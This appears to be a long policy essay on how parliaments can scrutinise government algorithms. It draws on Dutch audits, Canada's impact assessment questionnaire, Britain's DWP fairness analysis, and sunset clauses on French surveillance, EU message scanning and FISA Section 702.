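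- Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, drew on answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI policy is becoming partisan.

Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns that it makes mistakes, but not how a threshold works. Legislators who answer a poll about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who don't.

A real test of knowledge would look more like one that the Royal Statistical Society commissioned in Britain. In 2022, about half of roughly 100 MPs correctly gave the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, up from 40% ten years earlier. A pollster could tell legislators how common fraud is and how often a system flags guilty and innocent people, then ask what share of the flagged people are innocent. Members who get it wrong could learn the few lines of arithmetic in a short briefing, but they couldn't learn the mathematics inside a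 learned model that way.

### What auditors found when they looked

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has inspected government algorithms for more than five years. Its report *Aandacht voor algoritmes* sets out the method, which covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. After trying the method on three algorithms, the auditors concluded that an algorithm doesn't have to be a black box. They later audited nine algorithms, six of which failed, and made recommendations on agreements with outside suppliers, IT management and checks for bias.

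For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. They had entered only 5% in the public Algorithm Register, so a member of parliament who relied on it would have missed the rest.

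The latest results, from May 2026, concern customs and the police.

Dutch customs officers use thousands of risk profiles to decide which shipments to inspect. Hundreds of these look for strategic goods, meaning military equipment and civilian products with a possible military use. The profiles are simple rule-based systems. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) examines a few of them. Some had produced one hit or none in 2024. Another was set up incorrectly, so all but one of its hits came from the wrong profile, and the remaining hit led to nothing. Another had 31 hits, some of which customs said were justified. Customs officials evaluated the profiles mainly by counting hits and inspections, without looking at what the inspectors had found.

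In 2024 customs carried out 500 more checks on strategic goods than agreed, so the policy appeared to be going well. The minister responsible for export controls reports to parliament on licences, but not specifically on checks of goods passing through the country. Customs also publicly describes all its strategic goods profiles as a single algorithm. A member of parliament could have read everything available without suspecting that some profiles hardly ever flagged anything.

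The police system, iTrechter, compares number-plate data from roadside cameras with profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers on a motorway team then decide which hits to follow up. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* checked 48 risks and found that the police had most of them wholly or partly under control. A public prosecutor must approve every profile beforehand, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police don't record what the motorway team's hits lead to, so nobody can work out how often the profiles are wrong. The software is also so old that it could break down irreparably, and the police have been planning to replace it for five years.

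The House's Committee on Digital Affairs sent questions about this audit, and the auditors had answered them by 9 June, less than three weeks after publication. On bias, they said the police had given objective reasons for the characteristics they used, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination, but had done nothing to prevent indirect discrimination, according to the Tweede Kamer. For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. By contrast, the committee that asked about SyRI in 2014 could question only the minister who ran the system.

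Members also asked several questions about matters the auditors said they had not investigated, such as whether the cameras themselves complied with privacy rules. The House can choose a theme for the annual audit, and for 2025 it chose risks in the collection and spending of taxes. The auditors themselves decided to examine algorithms in customs and the police, and informed the House in a letter (Algemene Rekenkamer).

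### Obstacles, and how far parliaments can remove them

Independent staff are the obvious remedy when a ministry briefs members about its own plans. They have no reason to make a bill look better than it is, and they remember what the ministry said last time. But they depend on the ministry for figures, so they need a right to demand them. With a similar right to documents, a parliamentary researcher might have obtained the legal advice on Robodebt that ministers refused to give the Senate.

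Secrecy is harder to deal with, but a closed session solves part of the problem when there are good reasons to keep the indicators from the public. The Dutch House already has a committee of party leaders that hears about the intelligence services in confidence. But its members can't repeat what they learn, so their colleagues and voters have to trust their judgment.

Auditors offer a better compromise for most systems. The customs report discloses how rarely some of the profiles found anything but, for security reasons, gives no details of how they work. The same approach would suit the British model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances.

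Lack of time is probably the most common obstacle. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution, introduced by a member as a prank, that praised Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". Few legislatures can make members read everything, but Zelizer's experiment suggests that legislators will make time for something short, since all 76 accepted a meeting. It would take five minutes to read a single page giving the number of people a system is expected to flag, the share of them who are innocent and the source of both figures.

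Party discipline can make a good briefing useless, because a member who understands that a system is flawed may still have to vote for it. In another of Zelizer's experiments, discussing bills in groups increased legislators' support for them, mostly among members of the party opposed to the sponsor's. These members had been marking down bills simply because the other party had proposed them, and they largely stopped after the discussions. The bills were not very divisive, so the effect may not carry over to issues like welfare or immigration. Still, the result suggests that briefing a whole committee together, before the parties have settled their positions, could help.

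When members leave office, the legislature loses what they have learned. Members of the Dutch House elected in October 2025 were questioning auditors eight months later about a police system that predated their election. Permanent committees and staff can preserve some of the knowledge. Zelizer found that after a state legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans, the median member of the lower house went from cosponsoring 12.5% of veterans bills to 4.7%. The drop may have had other causes, but it didn't occur for bills on other subjects.

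Parliaments could also give themselves a right to test systems. For a rule-based system, a committee would only need a few made-up cases. If Australian senators had submitted one imaginary claimant who worked for half the year and then went on benefits, Robodebt would have calculated a debt that the claimant did not owe.

For a learned model, auditors could run the software on 1,000 past cases in which investigators had found nothing wrong. If it flagged 100 of them, it would wrongly flag roughly 10% of innocent people, give or take two percentage points, and the committee could learn this without seeing the indicators. The figure could still mislead, because investigators had chosen those 1,000 people for a check and they may look more suspicious than ordinary claimants. Amsterdam's training data had the same weakness. A committee can only test a system that already exists, so if the bill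 comes first, members would have to write the test into it and require the ministry to pass it before the system goes live.

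## Do impact assessments tell lawmakers what they are agreeing to?

Impact assessments seldom tell lawmakers what they are agreeing to, because officials usually write the more informative kind after the vote. An *impact assessment* is a structured written study of whom a law or system may harm, and how, made before it takes effect. Members can read a ministry's assessment of a bill before they vote, but often nobody has built the software yet. An agency can describe the data, the model and the errors when it later assesses a particular system, but by then parliament has normally granted the power.

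### Assessments that come with a bill

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) make banks search for accounts that receive benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the legal limit. The government published an impact assessment with the bill, so MPs could debate how much money it was expected to save. But DWP specifies the signs of ineligibility in its notices to the banks, and those signs largely determine how many innocent people the department looks into.

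European data protection law sometimes lets an assessment of a bill replace an assessment of the system it authorises. Organisations normally have to assess risky processing of personal data before they start. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a public body can generally skip this step if the government already did it as part of a general impact assessment when adopting the law. The Dutch State argued along these lines when it defended SyRI with the assessment made for the legislation. The exemption makes sense when drafters can describe the processing completely in advance, as with a register of car owners, but not when the law lets officials build risk models and choose the indicators later.

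A government can also leave the study out, as the European Commission did when it proposed ETIAS.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has one of the oldest and most detailed duties to assess individual systems. Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that sets rules for departments), described the idea in a 2018 proposal, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The stated aim was to recommend "how to deploy the initiative", not whether to deploy it at all, and the procedure still reflects that starting point.

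The duty comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes a senior official responsible for completing the assessment and releasing the results before a system goes into production. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the process runs like this:

1. At the start of the design phase, a team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The 16 questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by the 20 about the effects on people (52). Others cover the reasons for automating, the algorithm and the type of decision.
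2. The team answers 41 questions about precautions, such as consultation, checks on data quality, audit trails and ways to appeal. These are worth up to 77 points.
3. If the precautions earn at least 80% of their points, the team deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage, puts the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the department's duties.
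5. Before launch, the team repeats the exercise to check that the answers match the system it actually built, and publishes the final version in English and French. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

An appendix to the directive sets out the duties. Some of the main ones are:

| Impact level | Score | Peer review | May software decide alone? |
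|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | Not required | Yes |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Yes |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | No, a person makes the final decision |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | No, a person makes the final decision |

According to Government of Canada guidance (2025), reviewers can come from other public bodies, universities, civil society or private firms, and must be able to get a security clearance. An earlier draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also required specific authority from the Treasury Board for Level IV systems. None of the levels requires a vote in Parliament.

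Under this scoring, a single point for, say, a better audit trail can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. Suppose a system collects 90 risk points, which is 53% and therefore Level III. If its precautions earn 62 points, the deduction applies and the score falls to 45%, or Level II. If they earn 61, there is no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

Missing information can also lower a system's level, because the Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about precautions, since an unknown precaution earns no points, but it means that unknown risks go uncounted. If the team behind the 90-point system could not answer questions that would have added six of those points, the score would be 84, just under 50%, and the system would drop to Level II. A department that knows little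 about its data could therefore face lighter duties than one that has investigated them.

A member of parliament also needs to know that the level reflects how much could go wrong and how seriously, not how often the software is wrong. A Level II rating for a visa model gives no definite information about how many good applications the model holds back.

### When the Canadian assessment arrives

One set of questions covers whether the project needs new legal authority, and why. A department that answered yes would have to go to Parliament or the cabinet before proceeding, so the assessment could in principle start a debate. But a broad enough statute lets officials answer no every time. Canada's immigration department has had such a statute since 2015. It published the assessment of its visa models, which rated them Level II, only in 2022, when they had been running for four years.

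Published assessments are more useful to a member who wants to ask questions afterwards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model in the Employment Insurance programme is 20 pages long and shows the points for each answer. The department says it wants to reduce a backlog of recalculations by putting the most important cases first. On one question it rated its system "very effective", which added no risk points. A member can read that claim and ask for the evidence, which nobody could do with SyRI.

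The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also holds an assessment of the part of the ArriveCAN travel app that recognised proof of vaccination. After a faulty update in summer 2022, the app wrongly told about 10,000 travellers to quarantine. Departments could hardly have predicted that from a questionnaire about a system's design, so they need to test updates as well as assess systems.

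It is hard to tell how many departments comply with the directive. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University found nearly 300 AI projects in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Some of the projects didn't need one, because the directive doesn't cover every use of AI and exempted systems from before April 2020. But there was no public list of the systems that needed an assessment, so members couldn't tell which ones were missing.

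The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* keeps changing. An earlier version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about precautions. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the responsible team considers the tool a work in progress and has revised both the questions and the scoring. Revising it is sensible, but a Level II rating from 2020 and one from 2026 may describe quite different risks as a result.

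### Duties in the EU, the Netherlands and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes software used to decide welfare claims and visa applications. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. Before first using a system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong.

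After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve anything, and does not mention parliaments. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, which members of parliament could read. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section closed to the public, and do not have to include the summary. Members will therefore learn least about the type of system that the ETIAS regulation created.

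The EU has also postponed the duty. An amendment in force since July moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a national parliament that authorises a welfare model can't rely on Article 27 for an assessment, although data protection law may still require one.

The Dutch have had a more thorough method since 2021, the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (human rights and algorithms impact assessment), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry. A team of lawyers, data specialists and managers first discusses why it wants an algorithm and which values are at stake. It then examines the data, the software and how the results will be used. Finally, it identifies the human rights affected, judges how seriously the algorithm interferes with them, and asks whether a less harmful method would work. The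 assessment gives no score, so the team has to write down its reasons, and it is normal for a team to decide against the algorithm.

In 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch House adopted a motion asking the government to make impact assessments compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate or make decisions about people, and to publish the results where possible. A motion doesn't bind public bodies as a statute would. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their AI systems.

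In the United States, the duty comes from the president's budget office. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and write an assessment of its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that can't meet the standards must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

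That is a stronger sanction than the Canadian questionnaire has, but Congress has no part in it, and a later administration can replace the memorandum, just as this one replaced its predecessor's. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI, and members of Congress who want to know what agencies are doing under a law they passed would have to start there. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked the inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported using AI.

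### Britain's fairness analysis

Britain is a good test of whether assessments can inform a legislature once a system is in use, because a committee of MPs asked for them early and kept asking. In November 2022, when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was already using its model for Universal Credit advances, the Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP report to Parliament each year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants. In October 2023 DWP promised that its 2023–24 accounts would include a first assessment, with a view on any bias it had detected and what it was doing about it.

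The Public Accounts Committee's *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23* (2023) also asked for the number of people whose legitimate claims the software delayed or reduced. At the hearing, DWP had refused to say when it would start using machine learning on a large scale, to avoid warning fraudsters, but said that ministers would know about the plans.

The accounts that followed mentioned a fairness analysis but left out its results, which the Public Law Project had to obtain under freedom of information law. In July 2025 DWP published a full assessment, covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compared how often the model flagged people from different groups and how often staff then rejected the flagged request, which DWP counts as a correct flag. A ratio of 1 means no difference:

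| Group, and who it is compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The Department for Work and Pensions concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it because of the results for age and nationality.

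The ratios imply that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly flagged, whatever share of the flags was correct. For example, if the model flagged 100 of 10,000 requests from UK nationals and half of those flags were correct, it would flag 227 of 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals. About 117 of those flags would be mistakes, compared with 50 for UK nationals.

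DWP's test for a "good" outcome is also lenient. DWP considered the result for couples good because both ratios were below 1, even though a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person. If half the flags on single people were correct, the model would wrongly flag 73 couples for every 50 single people.

DWP published only ratios, so outsiders cannot work out how many flags were wrong in total. Schofield (2025), then DWP's most senior official, wrote in a letter to the committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Outsiders could calculate the share of correct flags if they also knew the total number flagged, but DWP withholds the scale of use from the model's entry in a public government register of algorithms. Where the register asks for impact assessments, DWP only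 repeats its conclusion that there are minimal concerns.

Even the figure DWP does give, that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample, is unclear. According to the assessment, the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the model could be at most twice as effective, because the sample's rate of fraud would be at least half that of the high-risk group. DWP presumably meant that it draws the same fraction of requests from each group, but a member who wanted to use the figure would have to ask DWP to confirm this.

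The assessment also has a larger gap, because DWP could test for discrimination by age but not by the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. Civil Service World quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". DWP could reply that people have a right not to disclose their ethnicity or religion, but it could at least reduce the problem by surveying a sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and keeping their answers separate from their claims.

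One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has seen more. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited DWP and examined classified information. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage from it, but the IMA can't publish the details. The finding about inputs is reassuring, but DWP's own figures show that the model still flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals.

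In July 2026 DWP sent the committee a letter about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Individual members still struggled to get figures. In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion DWP upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests for payment to ordinary staff, but the answer gave Spencer none of the figures he asked for. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To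 Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model to choose which existing claims its staff should review.

Disclosure is growing but patchy elsewhere in government. The Public Accounts Committee found only 125 entries in the register of algorithms in early 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

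Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants Parliament to legislate. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for compulsory transparency, prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a single independent oversight body that can impose penalties. It also argues that having a person somewhere in the process does not amount to meaningful human involvement, the safeguard DWP relies on most. Prior approval would remedy the main weakness of DWP's assessments, that DWP alone decides how to act on them, but it would not by itself bring an assessment before Parliament in time for a vote.

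### Do assessments ever stop a project?

The usual criticism is that an agency assessing its own plan will find it acceptable. DWP's conclusion fits that pattern, as does a questionnaire in which officials rate their own system as very effective. But self-assessment had some effect at DWP, which decided to retrain its model because its analysis showed that flags on older people were less often correct. Without the analysis, it might not have known.

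Projects have ended when someone other than the developers checked the work. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security abandoned ADVISE, a tool for finding patterns in large data sets, after reviewers found that staff had tested it on real people's information without the legally required privacy assessments. The department also cited cheaper commercial software, so the missing assessments may not have been the only reason. In 2020 the developers of a British police model for predicting serious violence discovered a data error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. An independent ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police and publishes its papers opposed continuing, and the work stopped.

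Testing on real cases can also reveal problems that a review on paper misses. Amsterdam's data protection officer approved Smart Check, and the city dropped it only after a live pilot.

Pressure from MPs can work faster than an impact assessment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to suspend claims routinely while staff looked into an AI flag. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs the practice stopped after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". People whose payments had stopped complained to their MPs, who did not need an assessment to see the harm. This depends on people knowing they have been affected, so it would do little for a traveller or claimant whom a system put under closer scrutiny without their knowledge.

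### What members would need before a vote

If the system already exists, the ministry could attach an assessment of it to the bill. The most useful page would contain absolute numbers. For the invented welfare system with the low threshold, it would show that the ministry expects to flag 11,400 of 100,000 claimants, that 9,800 of those flagged will be innocent, and how both figures differ between groups. It would also list what the ministry doesn't know, and treat each unknown as a risk instead of giving it the lowest score. Auditors or another body outside the ministry would need to have access to the software and check the figures.

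If the system doesn't exist yet, officials can still assess the widest use that the bill would allow. For SyRI, that would have meant describing what the minister could do with all 17 categories of data and any technique, rather than what the ministry had in mind. The German constitutional court judged the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg by the widest use they allowed. Such an assessment can't include an error rate, but it would show lawmakers how much they were leaving open, and a ministry that disliked the result could narrow the bill.

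The bill could then forbid the ministry to start using the system until it has assessed the finished version and a parliamentary committee has approved the result. Canada already requires a second assessment at this point, so this would add little work, but the approval would cause delay and take up members' time. Parliament could limit the requirement to systems that affect people's income, liberty or right to enter a country, and require new approval when the share of innocent people flagged rises above the figure members accepted.

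## Do sunset clauses let lawmakers withdraw their agreement?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gives lawmakers a real chance to withdraw the power, but they seldom do, and almost never because an evaluation found that it didn't work. Sunset clauses matter for automated systems because lawmakers' approval of a finished version, even one with good test results, covers only that version. If officials change the threshold or the data the following year, lawmakers need another chance to say no.

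### Who has to find the votes

Members who regret an ordinary statute need a majority to repeal it, but a power with a sunset clause ends unless a majority votes to renew it.

In a hypothetical assembly of 100, 40 members want to keep a scoring system as it is, 35 want to keep it with stricter limits, and 25 want to end it. If the law is permanent and the government controls the agenda, it can keep the system unchanged by never scheduling a bill to limit it. With a sunset clause, the government needs 51 votes to keep the system, so it has to bargain with the 35 who want stricter limits.

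The shift is even larger where several institutions must agree. Either house of the US Congress can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it, whereas repealing a statute requires a vote of both houses, and the president can veto the repeal. The European Parliament can hardly ever start a repeal, because the Commission has almost the sole right to propose EU laws, so an end date gives members a veto they would otherwise lack.

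Review clauses and experimental laws resemble sunset clauses but work differently. A *review clause* obliges the government to evaluate a law and report, but the law stays in force whatever the report finds. The EU's directive on airline passenger data had a review clause, and it stayed in force even though the review showed how often the software was wrong. An *experimental law* is temporary, like a law with a sunset clause, but it also limits the power to certain places, people or events so that the effects can be studied before the legislature decides whether to extend the power to everyone.

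### The case for temporary laws, and the doubts

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that temporary laws suit subjects on which lawmakers lack information, such as new technologies. Parliament can act before it knows everything, learn from the results and then correct the law. Critics object that nobody can plan around a law that may expire. Ranchordás answers that a law with a known end date can be more predictable than a permanent one that the government amends whenever it turns out badly.

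English parliaments were passing temporary statutes centuries ago. In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Antonios Kouroutakis argues that sunset clauses protect the separation of powers, because a government that wants to keep an exceptional power must ask the legislature to renew it. They also make compromise easier, since opponents can accept for three years a law they would never accept permanently.

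That last advantage can easily become a drawback. If members who would have rejected a permanent power accept a trial, and renewal is then more or less automatic, the clause has led them to approve what they would otherwise have refused. In *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018), Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied temporary laws in Israel and concluded that they mostly fell short of scholars' hopes for them as experiments.

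A later Israeli case shows that a sunset clause can work as designed and still achieve little. In 2003 the Knesset passed a temporary law restricting family reunification with Palestinians from the occupied territories, and repeatedly renewed it. In July 2021 a renewal vote tied at 59 to 59, so the law lapsed. An ordinary statute would have stayed in force after a tied vote to repeal it. Eight months after the lapse, the Knesset passed the restrictions again.

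### France's intelligence algorithms

In July 2015 the French parliament let the intelligence services use software that searches telecoms connection data, such as who contacted whom and when, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. According to the Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a separate government unit runs the software, and the intelligence services can see the data behind an alert only after a further authorisation. An independent commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion before that authorisation.

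The power was experimental and set to end on 31 December 2018, with a government report due six months earlier. But the first algorithm went live only in October 2017, and that month parliament moved the end date to 2020. The extension was reasonable, because a report in mid-2018 would have covered only a few months of use. In December 2020 parliament added another year, and in July 2021 it made the power permanent.

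The intelligence services told parliament in 2020 that the algorithms' results were still limited, and blamed this partly on the narrow range of data, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a small group of members of both houses with access to classified information. Parliament responded with the 2021 act, which let the algorithms use full web addresses (URLs). These can show what article somebody read or what they typed into a search engine. According to a later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the French data protection authority had warned that this greatly changed the technique's reach.

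The only real cut to this power came from the Conseil constitutionnel, in June 2025. Nobody had referred the 2021 act to it, but the court was now reviewing parliament's recent extension of the algorithms to organised crime. It struck down both the extension and the use of web addresses, holding that parliament hadn't limited the use of web addresses enough.

In 2024, parliament started a second trial under the permanent power, letting the algorithms look for foreign interference and threats to national defence until 1 July 2028.

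The delegation reviewed the technique in spring 2026. Its members saw the parameters of some of the algorithms, which is more than any member of the European Parliament can expect to see of the ETIAS indicators. They found that the services had launched eight algorithms since 2017 and six were still running. Designing one took about eighteen months. Not all had produced the expected results, but the delegation thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. It supported bringing web addresses back.

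Parliament did so in the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), with tighter rules on which addresses the software may use. It also allowed the algorithms to be used against drug and arms trafficking, and moved the end of the trial to 1 July 2029. From that day, the algorithms may be used only against terrorism unless parliament intervenes, but the permission to use web addresses against terrorism has no end date.

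The act also orders a report on foreign interference and defence "before 1 July 2026", a deadline that fell six weeks before the president signed the act. A fuller report is due by 1 January 2029, and the delegation will receive a version that describes the algorithms. Since 2015, services that request renewal of an algorithm have had to state how many detections it made and analyse how relevant they were, but these requests go to the prime minister and the CNCTR, not to parliament.

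### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges, and people entering forbidden areas. The software could not use facial recognition. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the scheme with reservations.

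This came closer to a proper experiment than the intelligence algorithms did. The power ended on 31 March 2025, and an independent committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Council of State, had to evaluate it before then. The committee reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly. It was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas and vehicles going the wrong way. It had difficulty detecting crowd surges, and it sometimes flagged vehicle headlights as fires. At the rail company SNCF, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false alarms and only 21 were relevant. The committee left it to politicians to decide whether to continue.

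Members had the results before the experiment's end date, and the results were mixed enough to justify treating the eight uses differently. Instead, in March 2025 parliament voted to extend the whole experiment to the end of 2027, through an amendment to a transport security bill.

On 24 April, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The experiment had lapsed three weeks earlier. It ended because of a rule about amendments, even though parliament had voted to keep it.

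The government then put the extension into its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted it, but the Assemblée nationale's law committee rejected the amendment. Green members proposed allowing the software only from September 2029 to March 2030, around the Games themselves, which would have tested whether the purpose was still the Olympics (Assemblée nationale). The Défenseure des droits, France's equality and rights ombudsman, had warned the evaluation committee that people could not in practice challenge the orders permitting the software in urgent court proceedings. In response, another amendment would have required officials to publish the orders at least a month ahead (Assemblée nationale).

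The extension to 2027 became law, and by July 2026 members were already proposing to extend the experiment to 2030 and cover more places (Assemblée nationale). Supporters said the Games had shown that the software was operationally useful and that giving it up would be "incomprehensible" (Assemblée nationale). The human rights association LDH complained in *Les libertés à l’épreuve des JO* (2026) that the authorities were using the lack of convincing results as the reason to prolong the experiment. Extending a trial because of unclear results can be sensible, but only if the next trial is designed to answer the questions the last one left open. A longer period and more places would not do that by themselves.

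### Scanning private messages

Unlike the French powers, the EU's temporary rule lets companies act, not public bodies. Regulation 2021/1232 made an exception to EU rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications so that providers of messaging, webmail and internet telephony could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. Their software compares images with digital fingerprints of known material, and some also uses machine-learning models to find new images or adults grooming children. If the software flags a family photograph by mistake, a stranger may look at it.

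The regulation was to apply until 3 August 2024, while the EU negotiated a permanent law. It required providers to publish their error rates, member states to supply statistics, and the Commission to report by August 2023 on whether the scanning was proportionate.

The Commission published its report in December 2023, over four months late and about three weeks after it had proposed an extension. Some providers had counted accounts and others individual images or messages, and the national statistics were incomplete. Nobody could reliably connect the providers' reports with convictions or rescued children. The Commission found no indication that the scanning was disproportionate, but such poor data would have made one difficult to find. Parliament and the Council extended the rule to 3 April 2026 with little change to what companies could do.

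A second report, in late 2025, had much the same gaps, and the Commission asked for two more years. This time, on 11 March 2026, members of Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Talks with the Council failed. On 26 March members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the rule expired on 3 April (European Parliament).

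Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* reports that four commissioners had warned of serious consequences and that the head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images, called the vote "a devastating failure". The rule lapsed for a little over three months. In July the EU reinstated it until 3 April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026).

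Parliament won an exclusion for encrypted messages but accepted 3 April 2028, the date the Commission had asked for all along. The exclusion is a smaller win than it looks, because providers can't read encrypted messages on their own servers anyway, so it mainly rules out scanning on people's phones. Still, the lapse allowed Parliament to get a limit that it hadn't got from the Council in March.

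### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a large automated collection power with a long history of sunsets, though it doesn't score people. Agencies choose foreign targets abroad, an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications. The collection includes messages between targets and Americans, and the FBI can search it for Americans without a warrant (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)).

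Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an end date in 2012, then renewed it for five years without changes. In January 2018 it renewed the law until the end of 2023, with modest limits on the FBI. After a short extension, Congress overhauled the law in April 2024, making 56 changes and setting the next end date for April 2026. The new act restricted the FBI's searches but also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. An expiring power ends unless a majority votes to renew it, but an amendment also needs a majority, so members who wanted to renew the power with a warrant requirement still needed a majority to add that requirement.

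There was plenty of evaluation in this case. FBI statistics show 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 act also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the searches, and the review found in October 2025 that the earlier widespread misuse had stopped. But searches rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, although the official transparency report said they had "slightly increased". According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), supporters and critics could not agree on what the numbers showed. One reason is that fewer improper searches reassured members who worried about abuse, but not those who think the constitution requires a warrant for every search.

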